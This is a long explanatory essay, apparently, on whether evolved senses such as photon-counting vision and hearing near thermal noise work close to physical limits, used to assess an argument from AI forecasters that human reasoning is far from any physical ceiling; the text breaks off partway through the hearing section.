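# Senses that work near the limits of physics, and whether human reasoning has a comparable ceiling

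## The argument, and what it means to reach a physical limit

A few animal senses perform about as well as the laws of physics allow. On a dark night the human eye responds to single photons, the smallest units of light, and the ear detects vibrations about as small as those that heat causes in its own parts. People often cite insect flight alongside these senses for its efficiency. Nobody has shown that human reasoning, meaning the learning, inference, planning and problem solving that follow sensing, is similarly close to a physical limit. Some people conclude that physics did not set the level of human intelligence, and that a mind built differently could exceed it.

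Biologists care about the contrast because it bears on how well natural selection optimizes organisms. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) care because it bears on how much room there is above the human level, and most of the people who draw the conclusion are forecasters.

### The argument in steps

- Premise 1: Some evolved senses and movements perform close to a physical limit.
- Premise 2: Human reasoning does not.
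- Premise 3: If a physical limit had stopped reasoning from improving, measurement would show reasoning close to that limit.
- Conclusion: Something else set the human level, and it can be exceeded.

No single author seems to have published these four lines together. Premise 1 is a long-standing theme of William Bialek, a theoretical physicist at Princeton. In a 2004 public lecture, *From photons to perception*, he described animal senses as "almost perfect" compared with what physics permits. Premise 2 and the conclusion both appear in *The Problem*, an introduction to the dangers of AI from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It says that humans are "very far from optimal on core scientific abilities", with mental arithmetic as its example, and that evolution has barely begun to explore the possible designs for a general intelligence. Premise 3 usually goes unstated,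 although the argument fails without it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, came closest to giving the argument in a single statement, in a late 2021 passage preserved in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an essay against him. He wrote that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel, may come close to 100% thermodynamic efficiency. But it is more than 1.5 billion years old, and all metabolism depends on it. He wrote that biology does much worse on the huge, complicated things that evolved recently, and he put the brain about a factor of a million short of the thermodynamic limits. Like the argument above, the passage contrasts an old system near its limit with a young one that is far from its limit and can be improved on. But his figure is for energy per computation. A brain could waste a great deal of energy and still draw the best possible conclusions from its evidence,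 so the figure, even if right, does not settle premise 2.

The first half of the conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 makes premise 3 believable. If no evolved system had ever been measured close to a physical limit, one could blame reasoning's poor results on bored subjects or clumsy experiments. The senses show that natural selection sometimes brings a system to a physical limit, and that experimenters can tell when it has.

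Premise 1 can also support the opposite conclusion. Jacob Cannell, whose view prompted the forum question *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, starts from the same example of eyes counting single photons. He adds that living cells work close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that any device must dissipate to erase one bit. From both examples, he infers that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, in which no trait can improve without another getting worse, and that the brain is probably one of them. Many forecasts depend on who is right. According to *Brain Efficiency*, if the brain is a million times short of the practical limits on energy use, hardware that matches it could still improve by about that much, but if the brain is already near those limits, the hardware would have very little room to improve.

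The two camps disagree mainly about how to read premise 2. If it means only that nobody has shown that reasoning is near a limit, Cannell's extrapolation from eyes to brains is a fair guess. The argument needs the stronger reading, that measurement shows reasoning is far from a limit, because that finding would outweigh the guess.

### Three things that can stop an improvement

The second half of the conclusion, that the human level can be exceeded, depends on what stopped further improvement. A physical limit is a bound that the laws of physics set on how well any device could do a task, whatever it is made of. A component limit is the best performance possible with the parts an organism has, such as neurons, muscle or receptor proteins. A local optimum is a design that no small change improves, although a very different design might be better.

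Light reaches the human eye in whole photons, and the number that arrive from a dim flash varies at random. This sets a physical limit on vision, because nothing at the back of the eye could detect a flash that happened to deliver no photons.

The component limit comes from rhodopsin, the protein that rod cells in the eye use to detect photons. Heat occasionally flips a rhodopsin molecule into the shape it takes when it absorbs light, and the rod then signals a photon that wasn't there. Bialek (2002), in *Thinking about the brain*, puts the rate at roughly once in a thousand years for each molecule. A rod holds about a billion of them, so it produces about one false signal a minute. A colder detector, or one made of another substance, would have a different rate, but a rod at body temperature can't avoid rhodopsin's.

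The wiring of the vertebrate eye is the standard candidate for a local optimum. The nerve cells lie in front of the rods, so light must cross them first, and the nerve fibres leave through a gap that causes the blind spot. In an octopus, the fibres run behind the receptors. No small mutation can turn a retina around, so if the octopus layout were better for us, selection working in small steps could not reach it. Whether it would be better is disputed, and Cannell argues that the vertebrate layout is, if anything, superior.

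A physical limit on reasoning would be a hard ceiling for both brains and machines. A component limit would constrain brains because they are built from neurons, but it would not apply to machines. At a local optimum, even neurons could support better reasoning, but only with a redesign that evolution cannot reach. Selection may also stop improving reasoning once the benefits of a better mind no longer outweigh its drawbacks.

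Writers easily confuse limits set by physics with limits of particular components or technologies. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* raises the possibility of a physical limit on "neuron-based intelligence", which would apply only to systems built from neurons. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* criticizes an argument that the brain's efficiency is unbeatable for moving from thermodynamics to engineering. A thermodynamic proof would apply to every future computer, whereas a claim that superconducting wires are impractical would stop being true if someone made them practical.

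### The ideal observer

Saying that a sense is 90% or 1% as good as possible requires knowing the best possible score. Vision scientists find that score by calculating how well an ideal observer, an imaginary decision-maker that uses all the information in a signal, would do.

Suppose that a detector gives a reading x, and that the reading came either from a flash (+) or from darkness (−). Let P(+) and P(−) be the chances of each beforehand, and let P₊(x) and P₋(x) be how probable the reading is under each. Bialek derives the rule that gets the most answers right: say "flash" whenever

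P(+) · P₊(x) > P(−) · P₋(x).

When flash and darkness are equally common, the rule is to pick whichever makes the reading more probable. When flashes are rare, "flash" requires stronger evidence. No one with only the same readings can do better on average.

With ordinary light sources, the number of photons absorbed from a dim flash follows the Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the chance of absorbing exactly n photons is e⁻ᵐ mⁿ / n!. When a flash yields 2 absorbed photons on average, the chance that none are absorbed is e⁻², or about 13.5%, and no detector can detect those flashes. The best possible hit rate is therefore 86.5%, and only a detector that responds to a single photon reaches it. One that needed two photons would catch 59% of the flashes, and one that needed five would catch about 5%.

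Suppose an experimenter gives this flash on half the trials and nothing on the rest. If the detector never gives false signals, the ideal observer answers "no flash" whenever it counts zero photons, and it is right 93% of the time. A person who scored 93% could not improve through any training or surgery that left the photon count unchanged.

The bound in that example applies only to absorbed photons. Suppose that the eye absorbs one in ten of the photons that reach it. Then 20 arrived on average, and a perfect detector at the front of the eye would miss e⁻²⁰ of the flashes, about two in a billion. The same person is therefore at the bound for absorbed photons but far from the bound for arriving ones. The first bound takes the eye's optics and pigment as given, so it is partly a component limit. An efficiency is meaningful only relative to a stated bound.

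For tasks where the signal sits in continuous noise, researchers score performance by d′ ("d-prime"). This is the gap between the average reading with the signal and the average reading without it, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. At d′ = 0 the observer is guessing. At d′ = 2, with signal and no signal equally common, the best rule gets about 84% right. Efficiency is then

efficiency = (d′ observed / d′ ideal)².

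Efficiency is the square of the ratio between an observer's d′ and the ideal d′. The ratio is squared because averaging N independent samples reduces the noise by a factor of √N, so d′ grows as √N. An observer with half the ideal d′ has an efficiency of 0.25 and does as well as an ideal observer using a quarter of the data.

Efficiency cannot exceed 1, so the room for improvement depends on the current score. The AI researcher François Chollet has compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where at some point any further improvement is marginal. Towell reports this comparison in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and mostly rejects it. If people reasoned at an efficiency of 0.9, the comparison would fit, and the argument's conclusion would be true but unimportant. At 0.01 the conclusion would also be true, and it would matter because reasoning could still become up to 100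 times more efficient.

Even an ideal observer makes mistakes, some of them systematic. Bialek (2024), in *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life*, works through the simplest case. A quantity x varies around zero with variance S, and the observer sees only y, which is x plus random noise of variance N. If x and the noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of x is y · S/(S + N). When noise and signal are equally strong, the ideal observer halves every reading and so systematically underestimates the size of x. Correcting this bias would increase the total error, because the random error would grow by more than the bias shrank. People and insects both misjudge the speed of low-contrast scenes, and Bialek suggests that some of these errors may be part of the best possible estimate. We therefore can't conclude much about premise 2 from a catalogue of human reasoning errors until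 someone calculates how many of them an ideal reasoner would also make.

### Bialek's programme

In *Physical limits to sensation and perception* (1987), Bialek brought together eyes that count photons, ears that detect vibrations the size of Brownian motion, chemical sensors that count single molecules and heat sensors that register thousandths of a degree. He wanted to make performance near the physical limits a general principle. He also wanted to extend this principle beyond the receptors, since many people who accepted that physics constrains a rod cell assumed that physics stops mattering once the signal enters the brain.

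His best evidence on that point came from blowflies. He and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck recorded from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron four layers of cells behind the fly's receptors, and reconstructed the movement of the scene from its electrical pulses. *Optimization principles and the physical limits to biological function* (Bialek, 2004), a commentary on his own papers, gives the error as about 0.06 degrees over 30 milliseconds. That is about twenty times finer than the spacing of the detectors in the fly's eye and about ten times finer than the blur from diffraction in its lenses.

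The fly can follow movements ten times finer than the width of the blur in its eye without breaking a law of optics, because that width limits how well an eye can separate two points. With enough photons, an observer can locate the middle of a blurred spot to within a small fraction of the spot's width. The limit on following a movement depends on both the blur and the random arrival of photons, and Bialek reports that the neuron comes very close to it. This limit takes the fly's lenses as they are, and a larger lens would blur less. Some of what Bialek calls physical limits are therefore limits for a device with a particular animal's optics.

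In his later work, Bialek turns the observation into a method. Cells in a fruit fly embryo can determine their position to about 1% of the embryo's length. A model of the genes that lay out the fly's body needs at least 56 adjustable numbers, and fitting them all explains little. Bialek instead asks which values would let the cells extract the most information about their position from a small number of molecules, then compares the answer with the measured network. Because this prediction has no free parameters, the comparison can show that it is wrong.

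Even so, Bialek is wary of the idea, calling it "perhaps dangerously mystical". He calls the broad version, in which organisms push towards physical limits wherever they can, "a radical view". In the 2002 lectures he worries that evidence for optimization might amount to a list of unrelated examples, since a brain does some tasks better than others. This worry does not affect premise 1, which covers only some systems, but it weakens Cannell's step from a few celebrated senses to evolved systems in general. In 2024 Bialek added that nobody knows how to weigh the benefit of, say, counting photons against the resources the machinery needs, or how long evolution would take to find the best balance. Learning and cognition were late and tentative additions to the programme. By his own account, as of 2004 he had tried only once to say how optimization might apply to them.

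### What a fair test needs

A claim that a system has reached or missed a limit requires a named task, a calculated bound for that task and a measured score on it. Each is easy to get wrong. Romain Brette, a neuroscientist who doubts that optimization describes evolution well, has objected that optimality arguments often don't specify what is being optimized. For the blowfly, choosing the wrong task gives a score ten times the limit, which is impossible.

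Several well-known studies report that single neurons carry nearly as much information as theory allows. These scores can mislead because, as Wong (2025) cautions in *A universal theorem of sensory information*, the calculations rest on assumptions about how neurons encode signals. Behavioural scores avoid this problem because they count correct answers, regardless of how the brain produced them.

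MIRI's example of mental arithmetic meets all three requirements. The task is clear, the bound is 100% correct, and people fall well short of it. This establishes the argument's conclusion for arithmetic, as pocket calculators already do. But MIRI grants that evolution did not optimize brains for arithmetic, so the low score doesn't show how close people come to the limit on problems where better reasoning would have helped their ancestors, such as guessing from little evidence what a rival is about to do.

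## Seeing single photons

Bialek and Cannell both start from the eye's response to single photons, which experimenters have studied since the 1940s. The claim that the eye can detect a single photon can mean that a rod cell produces a signal when it absorbs one, or that a person notices it. Rods certainly respond to single photons, but it is still disputed whether people notice them. The best recent evidence suggests that the nervous system discards nearly all photons that arrive alone.

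### From the cornea to the rod

Most photons that reach the eye never produce a signal. In *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024) estimated the losses in the eye to work out how many photons their volunteers absorbed from a dim flash. The cornea, lens and fluid pass about 45% of blue-green light, the colour to which rods are most sensitive. The team's figures for the size and density of rods imply that rods cover about 54% of the tested patch of retina and absorb about 84% of the light that lands on them. About two-thirds of the photons that rhodopsin absorbs cause photoisomerization, the change of shape that starts a signal.

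| Stage | Share that gets through | Photons left out of 100 at the cornea |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the cornea, lens and fluid | 45% | 45 |
| Landing on a rod | 54% | 24 |
| Absorption by rhodopsin | 84% | 21 |
| Photoisomerization | 67% | 14 |

*Testing the Limits of Human Vision with Quantum States of Light*, a doctoral thesis in physics (Holmes, 2017), puts the total lower, at 5–10%, partly because it assumes that a rod absorbs only half of the photons that hit it. Nobody can measure the total accurately in a living eye, and this uncertainty matters in the dispute over whether people see single photons.

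In darkness, a steady current of sodium and calcium ions flows into each rod through channels that a messenger molecule, cGMP, holds open. A rhodopsin molecule that has changed shape sets off reactions that reduce the amount of cGMP. These reactions amplify the signal. According to Holmes's thesis, one molecule catalyses at least 1,000 reactions in a second, hundreds of channels close, and more than 10,000 ions stay outside the cell. The current dips, reaching its lowest point after about 140 milliseconds, and the rod changes the amount of transmitter it releases to the next cell. *A Cambrian origin for vertebrate rods* reports that lampreys, whose line split from that of jawed vertebrates very early, have photoreceptors with single-photon responses in the same range.

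Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau recorded these dips in 1979. They used suction to hold a living toad rod in a glass pipette, where an electrode measured the cell's current, and exposed the rod to very dim flashes. Identical flashes sometimes produced no response, sometimes a pulse of a standard size and sometimes a larger one, as the Poisson distribution predicts if each flash delivers zero, one or two photons. Later recordings from monkey rods showed the same pattern. Because an ordinary dim light can deliver two photons by chance, another group repeated the toad experiment with a source that emits one photon at a time, and the rods still responded.

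### How many photons a person needs

Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne had inferred the rod's sensitivity in 1942, without recording from any cell. Each of the three sat in the dark, looked at flashes that delivered an average of 50 to 400 photons to the cornea, and said after each one whether he had seen it. They assumed that a person sees a flash whenever the visual system detects at least K photons. If N photons reach the cornea on average and a share ρ of them is detected, the chance of seeing the flash is

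P(seen) = Σ e^(−ρN) (ρN)ⁿ / n!, summed over every n from K upwards.

The formula has two unknowns, ρ and K. On a graph of the chance of seeing a flash against the logarithm of its brightness, changing ρ shifts the whole curve sideways, while changing K alters how steeply it rises. If one photon were enough, a flash would have to become 22 times brighter for the chance of seeing it to go from 10% to 90%. If the threshold were six photons, it would have to become only three times brighter. The experimenters could therefore find K from the steepness of their curves without knowing how much light the eye loses. The best-fitting values of K for the three men were 5, 6 and 7.

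The flash covered about 500 rods. When seven photons land at random among them, the chance that any two hit the same rod is about 4%. Almost every rod that contributed to seeing the flash must therefore have responded to a single photon.

The inference about rods has held up better than the threshold. An observer asked whether a flash was visible must decide how sure to be before saying "yes", and a cautious person will say "no" to flashes that produced a faint impression. H. A. van der Velden encouraged his observers to accept more false alarms, and in 1944 he reported a threshold of one or two photons. In 1972 Barbara Sakitt asked observers to rate flashes from 0 to 6. The ratings rose in proportion to the number of photons, as if people were counting signals, and Sakitt, who was one of the observers, seemed to start counting at one. Her conclusion depends on the assumption that about 3%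 of the photons reaching the cornea were detected.

Other observers have done much worse. The fits in *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* put the average threshold at 815 photons at the cornea, with a range from 181 to 3,051. If 8% of those photons are absorbed, as Hecht estimated, the average observer needed to absorb about 65. In a 2017 review, Takeshita and colleagues found estimates of the human minimum that ran from a few photoisomerizations to several tens.

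A forced-choice test removes the effect of caution. The experimenter presents a flash on the left or the right, or in one of two time intervals, and the observer has to choose. Someone who never sees the flash will be right half the time, so a score reliably above 50% shows that the observer detected some of the light. Holmes tested four people with flashes of about 30 photons at the cornea, and they were right in 54% of 1,450 trials. Hecht's observers had never reported seeing flashes of 24 to 47 photons in 235 trials, so caution must have accounted for part of their threshold.

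The 54% score also shows how much light people fail to use. If the eye detects 10% of the photons that reach it, it detected an average of three photons per flash, and at least one in 95% of the flashes. An observer who noticed every detected photon would have scored about 97%. Even if the eye detects only 5%, that observer would have scored 89%.

### False signals in the dark

Horace Barlow proposed in 1956 that noise inside the retina explains why a person might need several photons to see a flash when one is enough to trigger a rod. This dark noise consists mostly of false signals that rods produce when heat activates a rhodopsin molecule, and later cells cannot distinguish these signals from those caused by photons.

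The rate for a single molecule is far too low to observe, but a rod contains so many that it can be calculated. A human rod holds about 10⁸ rhodopsin molecules. If the rod produces one false signal every 90 seconds, the figure in Holmes's thesis, each molecule changes shape on its own about once in

10⁸ × 90 seconds = 9 × 10⁹ seconds, or roughly 300 years.

If a rod produced one false signal every three minutes, a rhodopsin molecule would last about 570 years on average before causing one. Bialek's figures of a billion molecules and a thousand years apply to a toad's rod, which contains about ten times as much rhodopsin and works at a lower temperature. Rhodopsin is very stable, but an eye has about 120 million rods, and at one false signal per rod every 90 seconds, they produce more than a million every second.

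For flashes that are fairly easy to see, the visual system adds up signals over about a tenth of a second (Holmes 2016, *Seeing single photons*). In that time, a patch of 500 rods, like the one Hecht's flash covered, would produce 0.56 false signals on average. An observer who said "yes" to any signal would report a flash on 43% of the trials in which there was none. Requiring two signals would cut the false alarms to 11%, and requiring five would cut them to about 0.03%. A person who strongly wanted to avoid false alarms would choose Hecht's threshold of 5 to 7, and a person who minded them less would choose van der Velden's threshold of one or two. Barlow thought that the visual system probably has a built-in threshold of two.

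If heat causes the noise that limits vision, a colder animal should see better in the dark. Ann-Christine Aho and colleagues tested this in 1988 on toads and frogs, whose bodies take the temperature of their surroundings. They measured the dimmest light in which the animals could still act on what they saw, then compared these thresholds, for species at different temperatures, with the estimated rate of heat-driven false signals in each retina. The lower the rate, the dimmer the light in which an animal could see. They concluded that cold animals can reach a sensitivity that no mammal or bird with similar optics could match. The evidence is a correlation, and toads differ from people in many ways besides temperature, but the result agrees with Barlow's explanation and with what physiologists know about rhodopsin.

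### What the retina discards

A rod sends its signal to a rod bipolar cell, which passes it to an AII amacrine cell. The signal then splits. One branch goes through ON bipolar cells to ON ganglion cells, which fire more when light increases, and the other goes through OFF bipolar cells to OFF ganglion cells, which fire less. The fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve, which carries the signal out of the eye. At each step, many cells feed into one, so a single ganglion cell collects signals from thousands of rods.

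Pooling signals from many rods can hide a response that occurs in only a few of them. Lecture slides from the University of Washington put the light level at the threshold of vision at about one photoisomerization per 10,000 rods, while every rod constantly produces electrical noise. If the noise in each rod had a standard deviation one-fifth the size of a single-photon response, and the next cell simply added up 10,000 rods, it would receive a signal of 1 against noise of 0.2 × √10,000 = 20, and the photon would be undetectable.

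A threshold at the first connection solves most of this problem. In the same example, suppose the connection passes only responses at least 0.8 times the size of the average single-photon response, and responses to photons vary by the same one-fifth. About 84% of the real signals get through, along with about 0.3 false ones from the whole pool. Raising the threshold to the full average size loses half the real signals but reduces the false ones a hundredfold, to about 0.003.

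Real retinas discard some single-photon responses to reject noise. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* (Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila, 2017) reports that about half of these responses disappear at the first connection in mice, and somewhat fewer in primates. According to the University of Washington slides, the benefit of rejecting noise outweighs the loss of photons, and the result is "near-optimal" at the threshold of vision.

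This threshold can't remove the false signals that rhodopsin causes, because they look the same as real ones, but another threshold in the ON branch can. A signal passes from ON bipolar cells to ON ganglion cells only when two or more rods in a pool of about 1,000 respond at nearly the same time. Real flashes produce such coincidences more often than random false signals do. Takeshita and colleagues report that this stage eliminates up to 90% of lone signals, both real and false. In their model, the ON branch needs a flash about 40% brighter than the OFF branch does to reach 75% correct, but it produces over 30 times fewer false alarms.

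Of 100 photons that reach the cornea one at a time, about 14 cause a photoisomerization. Roughly 7 to 14 of the resulting signals pass the first connection, and about one gets through to an ON ganglion cell. The OFF branch lacks the ON branch's coincidence threshold, so signals from lone photons do leave the eye on that route, mixed with much more noise. A person could see single photons if the brain could use the OFF cells' signals or the few lone signals that pass the ON threshold.

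### Can a person see one photon?

Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, tried to settle the question by shining a laser on a crystal, which occasionally split one ultraviolet photon into two of lower energy. A camera caught one of each pair, and the other went towards the eye. When the camera registered exactly one photon, the experimenters knew that at most one was heading for the eye, which nobody can guarantee with an ordinary lamp or laser.

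Three men in their twenties sat in a light-proof chamber. On each trial they heard two sounds 800 milliseconds apart, chose the one they thought came with a photon, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. In 2,420 of the 30,767 trials, the camera had registered exactly one photon, and on those trials they were right 51.6% of the time. Guessing would do at least this well with probability 0.0545 (the P value), just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. On the 242 of these trials with the highest confidence rating, they were right 60% of the time (P = 0.001).

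Because of losses in the apparatus, a photon reached the eye on only about a fifth of the selected trials, and Tinsley and colleagues estimated that the eye detects about 30% of the photons that reach it. A photon therefore produced a signal on about 6% of the selected trials. Even someone who noticed every signal and guessed on the other trials would score only 53%, compared with 50% by chance.

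The estimate of 30% is much higher than the others. The best possible score falls to about 51.4% at the 14% implied by Kilpeläinen's figures, and to 51% at Holmes's upper figure of 10%. The measured 51.6% is consistent with these ceilings, given its margin of error of one percentage point, but scoring that close to them would mean the men used essentially every photon their rods detected. This is hard to believe of people who score 54% when three photons are detected on average.

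Scientists in the field were initially enthusiastic. Paul Kwiat, a physicist at the University of Illinois, told Scientific American's *People May Sense Single Photons* that the study "finally answers a long-standing question". Five months later Holmes, whose doctoral research Kwiat directed, wrote that she and her colleagues found the result ambiguous. Her thesis gives the objections in full:

- The P value of 0.0545 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only scores above 50% as evidence. A two-tailed test, which also allows for scores below 50%, gives 0.11.
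- The men scored 50.5% on trials in which the camera registered no photon. A direct comparison between those trials and the selected ones gives a P value of 0.29.
- The score of 60% on high-confidence trials is too good. Holmes calculated that the best score the men could have achieved on them was about 52.6%.
- Only about 20 of the 242 high-confidence trials should have produced any signal in a rod.

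The choice between one-tailed and two-tailed tests is debatable, since the hypothesis does predict a score above 50%. The objection to the high-confidence trials is more damaging. Tinsley and colleagues say that the ceiling of 53% does not apply to these trials, because people choose the top rating more often when they have seen something. Holmes allowed for this, but estimated that the men gave the top rating to 13.9% of the trials with a signal and 9.8% of those without. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether a photon had been detected, and the high-confidence trials contained only slightly more signals than the rest. The most likely explanation for a score so far above the ceiling is luck in a small sample.

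Tinsley and colleagues also reported that one photon seemed to make the next easier to see. The men were right 56% of the time within ten seconds of an earlier photon and 51% of the time on the other selected trials, a rate that guessing could easily produce. The team suggested that a photon temporarily makes the visual system more sensitive. This could be true, but each extra way of dividing the 2,420 trials is another chance to find a pattern by luck.

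A convincing test would need far more trials. Holmes calculated that with her own source, an eye that detects 10% of photons and an observer who notices every signal, the expected score is 51.9%, and a study would need about 7,140 trials to have a 90% chance of distinguishing this from guessing. If observers notice only half of the signals, the study would need 28,410 trials, and a full set of control trials would quadruple that number. If only one photon in 100 gets past the retina's thresholds, the expected score is 50.5% even with a source that delivers a photon on every trial, and the same calculation gives roughly 105,000 trials before any controls.

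### Detecting a flash and comparing two

Kilpeläinen and colleagues approached the question without a single-photon source. They compared how well people detect a flash with how well they tell which of two flashes is brighter, and looked for the effect that a threshold should have on the answers.

An ideal observer who counts every photoisomerization without error can detect a flash more easily than tell it from a brighter one. This observer picks which of two intervals contained a flash correctly 75% of the time when the flash causes only 0.69 photoisomerizations on average, because 1 − e^(−0.69)/2 is 0.75. For the same accuracy in distinguishing a flash that causes 20 on average from a brighter one, the brighter flash must cause about 4.5 more, because the count varies more when the average is higher.

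A threshold can reverse this. Suppose the visual system ignores anything below six signals, and noise supplies two. A faint flash in darkness has to supply about four more before it has any effect. But when someone compares two flashes that each supply at least four, every extra photon in the brighter one has an effect. People with a threshold should therefore need a smaller increase in light to tell two dim flashes apart than to see a flash at all. Noise alone can't produce this pattern.

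Five observers spent 30 minutes in the dark and then did about 500 trials per session, choosing which of two 20-millisecond flashes was brighter or, when one was blank, which interval contained the flash. On average, their ability to compare flashes came close to the limit set by random variation in the number of photoisomerizations, but their ability to detect a flash was far from it, and all five observers showed this gap.

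The team recorded from 54 ON and 11 OFF ganglion cells in macaque retinas and calculated how well an ideal observer could do each task from the cells' electrical pulses. The ON cells showed the same pattern as the people and came close to the limit when comparing flashes. The OFF cells behaved as if they had no threshold and were clearly worse at comparing flashes. The two types did about equally well at detection. An ideal observer needed 6.7 photoisomerizations for 75% correct from an ON cell and 4.9 from an OFF cell, a difference that could be chance.

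Since people resembled the ON cells, the team concluded that human vision in near-darkness depends on the ON branch, as earlier experiments had shown in mice. The comparison task was easiest at somewhat brighter flashes for people than for the cells, and the team's model could reproduce this difference only with another threshold after the retina, presumably in the brain. The existence of a threshold is well supported because every observer showed the pattern, but its location in the brain is less certain because the evidence comes from fitting a model that compares people with monkey cells.

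Kilpeläinen and colleagues went further, saying their results answer the question of whether humans can see one photon. Their case rests partly on an experiment by Jussi Tiihonen and others on the team that used nearly the same single-photon method as Tinsley's, with more trials and more flash strengths. The observers did no better than chance. In 2024 the team described the experiment as in preparation, and as of October 2026 it does not appear to have been published. Without the number of trials, nobody outside the team can judge whether it was large enough to detect an edge of half a percentage point.

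Other researchers still treat the question as open. In *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments*, van der Reep and Löffler (2026) cite both Tinsley's result and the challenge to it. They note that experimenters have aimed their flashes at angles from 7 to 23 degrees away from the centre of gaze, which makes results hard to compare, and calculate that flashes aimed 12.6 degrees below the centre of gaze would reach the densest rods. Their group at Leiden University is preparing its own single-photon test. In *One photon in a sea of darkness* (Vanderleek, 2025), Löffler says he does not know how it will turn out.

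The evidence makes it very unlikely that people routinely see single photons, but it does not rule out a tiny advantage over guessing, because the ON threshold lets some lone signals through. That advantage would barely affect the argument about limits, since a person who noticed one lone photon in 100 would still miss nearly all of them.

### Which parts are at a limit

A rod can respond to a single photon, which is the physical limit because no detector can respond to less. But the eye is far from the physical limit in the share of photons it detects. It turns at most about 14% of them into signals, while the camera in Tinsley's experiment detects about 95%.

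Dark noise is a component limit, and the cold toads show that even a detector made of similar parts can be quieter.

Ganglion cells detect flashes much less well than a perfect counter of photoisomerizations would, but they come closer to the limit set by noise in the rods. An ON ganglion cell collects signals from about 6,880 rods. If each rod produces one false signal every 90 seconds to three minutes, the cell would receive four to eight false signals in a tenth of a second. An ideal observer would need two to three photoisomerizations to detect a flash against that noise, compared with 0.69 without it. The measured cells needed 4.9 and 6.7, which is within a factor of about three of the limit with noise and seven to ten times the limit without it. The estimate is rough because the time over which the cells add up signals is uncertain.

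The same false signals barely affect the comparison of two flashes. To tell a brighter flash from one that causes 20 photoisomerizations, an ideal observer needs about 5 extra photoisomerizations with the false signals and 4.5 without them. This helps explain how people can come close to the noise-free limit on this task while falling far short of it when detecting a flash.

For premise 1, comparing dim flashes is therefore better evidence than seeing single photons. It involves the whole system, from the rods to a person's decision, and people perform close to a limit set by the randomness of light. But this limit already allows for the photons lost in the eye. People's efficiency is at most about 14% when measured against all the photons that reach the cornea. A camera that detected 95% of those photons and added no noise could distinguish flashes with a difference in brightness about 2.6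 times smaller than people can.

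## Hearing near thermal noise

A photon of blue-green light carries about 95 times kT, the typical energy of thermal noise (random motion caused by heat), so heat rarely produces a signal that could be mistaken for a photon. Sound does not arrive in such large packets. The energy of a barely audible sound is spread over many sensory cells, and heat shakes each of them all the time (Reichenbach and Hudspeth, 2014, *The physics of hearing*). Two kinds of thermal noise could limit hearing, the random pressure of air on the eardrum and the random movement of parts inside the ear, but only one of them comes close to doing so in people.

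### From the eardrum to the nerve

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure that pushes the eardrum in and out. Three small bones pass this movement to the cochlea, a coiled tube filled with fluid, where it sets off a wave along an elastic strip called the basilar membrane. The strip's stiffness and mass change along its length, so the wave grows to a peak at a place that depends on its frequency. High notes peak near the entrance and low notes near the far end.

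Hair cells sit on this membrane. Each has a hair bundle on top, a cluster of stiff rods arranged in rows of increasing height. A fine protein thread, the tip link, joins the tip of each rod to the side of its taller neighbour. When the bundle tilts towards its tall side, the links tighten and pull open ion channels. Positive ions flow in, and the cell releases a transmitter that makes nerve fibres fire. The links pull on the channels directly, without the chain of chemical reactions that a rod cell in the eye needs.

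*Direct mechanical stimulation of tip links in hair cells through DNA tethers* (2016) tested this mechanism by attaching magnetic beads to the links and pulling on them. Currents flowed into the cells even though the experimenters had not tilted the bundles, and blocking the channels stopped the currents.

Mammals have two types of hair cell. About 95% of the nerve fibres that carry sound signals to the brain connect to the inner hair cells, while the outer hair cells mainly amplify the vibration.

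### The energy of the faintest sound

At the frequencies people hear best, about 1 to 4 kHz, the usual figure for the threshold pressure at the eardrum is 2 × 10⁻⁵ pascals. This defines 0 decibels, and every 20 decibels above it multiplies the pressure by ten. The pressure corresponds to an intensity of about 10⁻¹² watts per square metre, so an eardrum of 0.6 cm² receives

10⁻¹² W/m² × 6 × 10⁻⁵ m² = 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ W.

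One cycle of a 1 kHz tone lasts a thousandth of a second and delivers 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. At body temperature, kT is 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so each cycle delivers about 14 kT.

This figure does not measure the ear's efficiency, though people quote it to show how close hearing is to thermal noise. The same intensity gives about 5 kT per cycle at 3 kHz, and a listener can use many cycles. In *How Exceptional Is the Ear?*, a review of popular claims about hearing, Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin (2025) assume 0.2 seconds of listening and a slightly smaller eardrum, and get about 2,000 kT. Reichenbach and Hudspeth cite work from the 1930s and 1940s that puts the total at only a few tens of kT, the energy of two or three cycles at 1 kHz. The estimates differ mainly because they assume different listening times.

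At the threshold of hearing, the eardrum moves by about a picometre, a hundredth of the diameter of a hydrogen atom. The basilar membrane moves by about 0.1 nanometres (nm), and Reichenbach and Hudspeth put the movement of the hair bundle at about 0.3 nm.

Heat moves the bundle much further. A bundle behaves like a spring of stiffness κ, and heat gives any spring an average energy of kT/2. Its typical random displacement x therefore satisfies κx²/2 = kT/2, so

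x = √(kT/κ).

Heat should move a hair bundle with a stiffness of 5 × 10⁻⁴ newtons per metre by about 2.9 nm. Winfried Denk, Watt Webb and A. J. Hudspeth measured the Brownian motion of frog hair bundles with a laser in 1989 and found a displacement of about 3 nm. Heat thus appears to move a bundle about ten times as far as the faintest audible sound does.

The comparison combines figures from different animals, and the experimenters removed the structures that normally rest on the bundles. Bergevin and colleagues note that nobody knows how far heat moves a bundle in a living mammal's cochlea. They rate the claim that the ear detects signals below thermal noise as "Unclear".

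### Noise in the air

Air molecules hit the eardrum at random, so the pressure on it fluctuates even in silence. L. J. Sivian and S. D. White estimated the size of this noise in 1933. Their formula for the average squared pressure between frequencies f₁ and f₂ is

p² = (8πρkT / 3v) × (f₂³ − f₁³),

where ρ is the density of air and v is the speed of sound.

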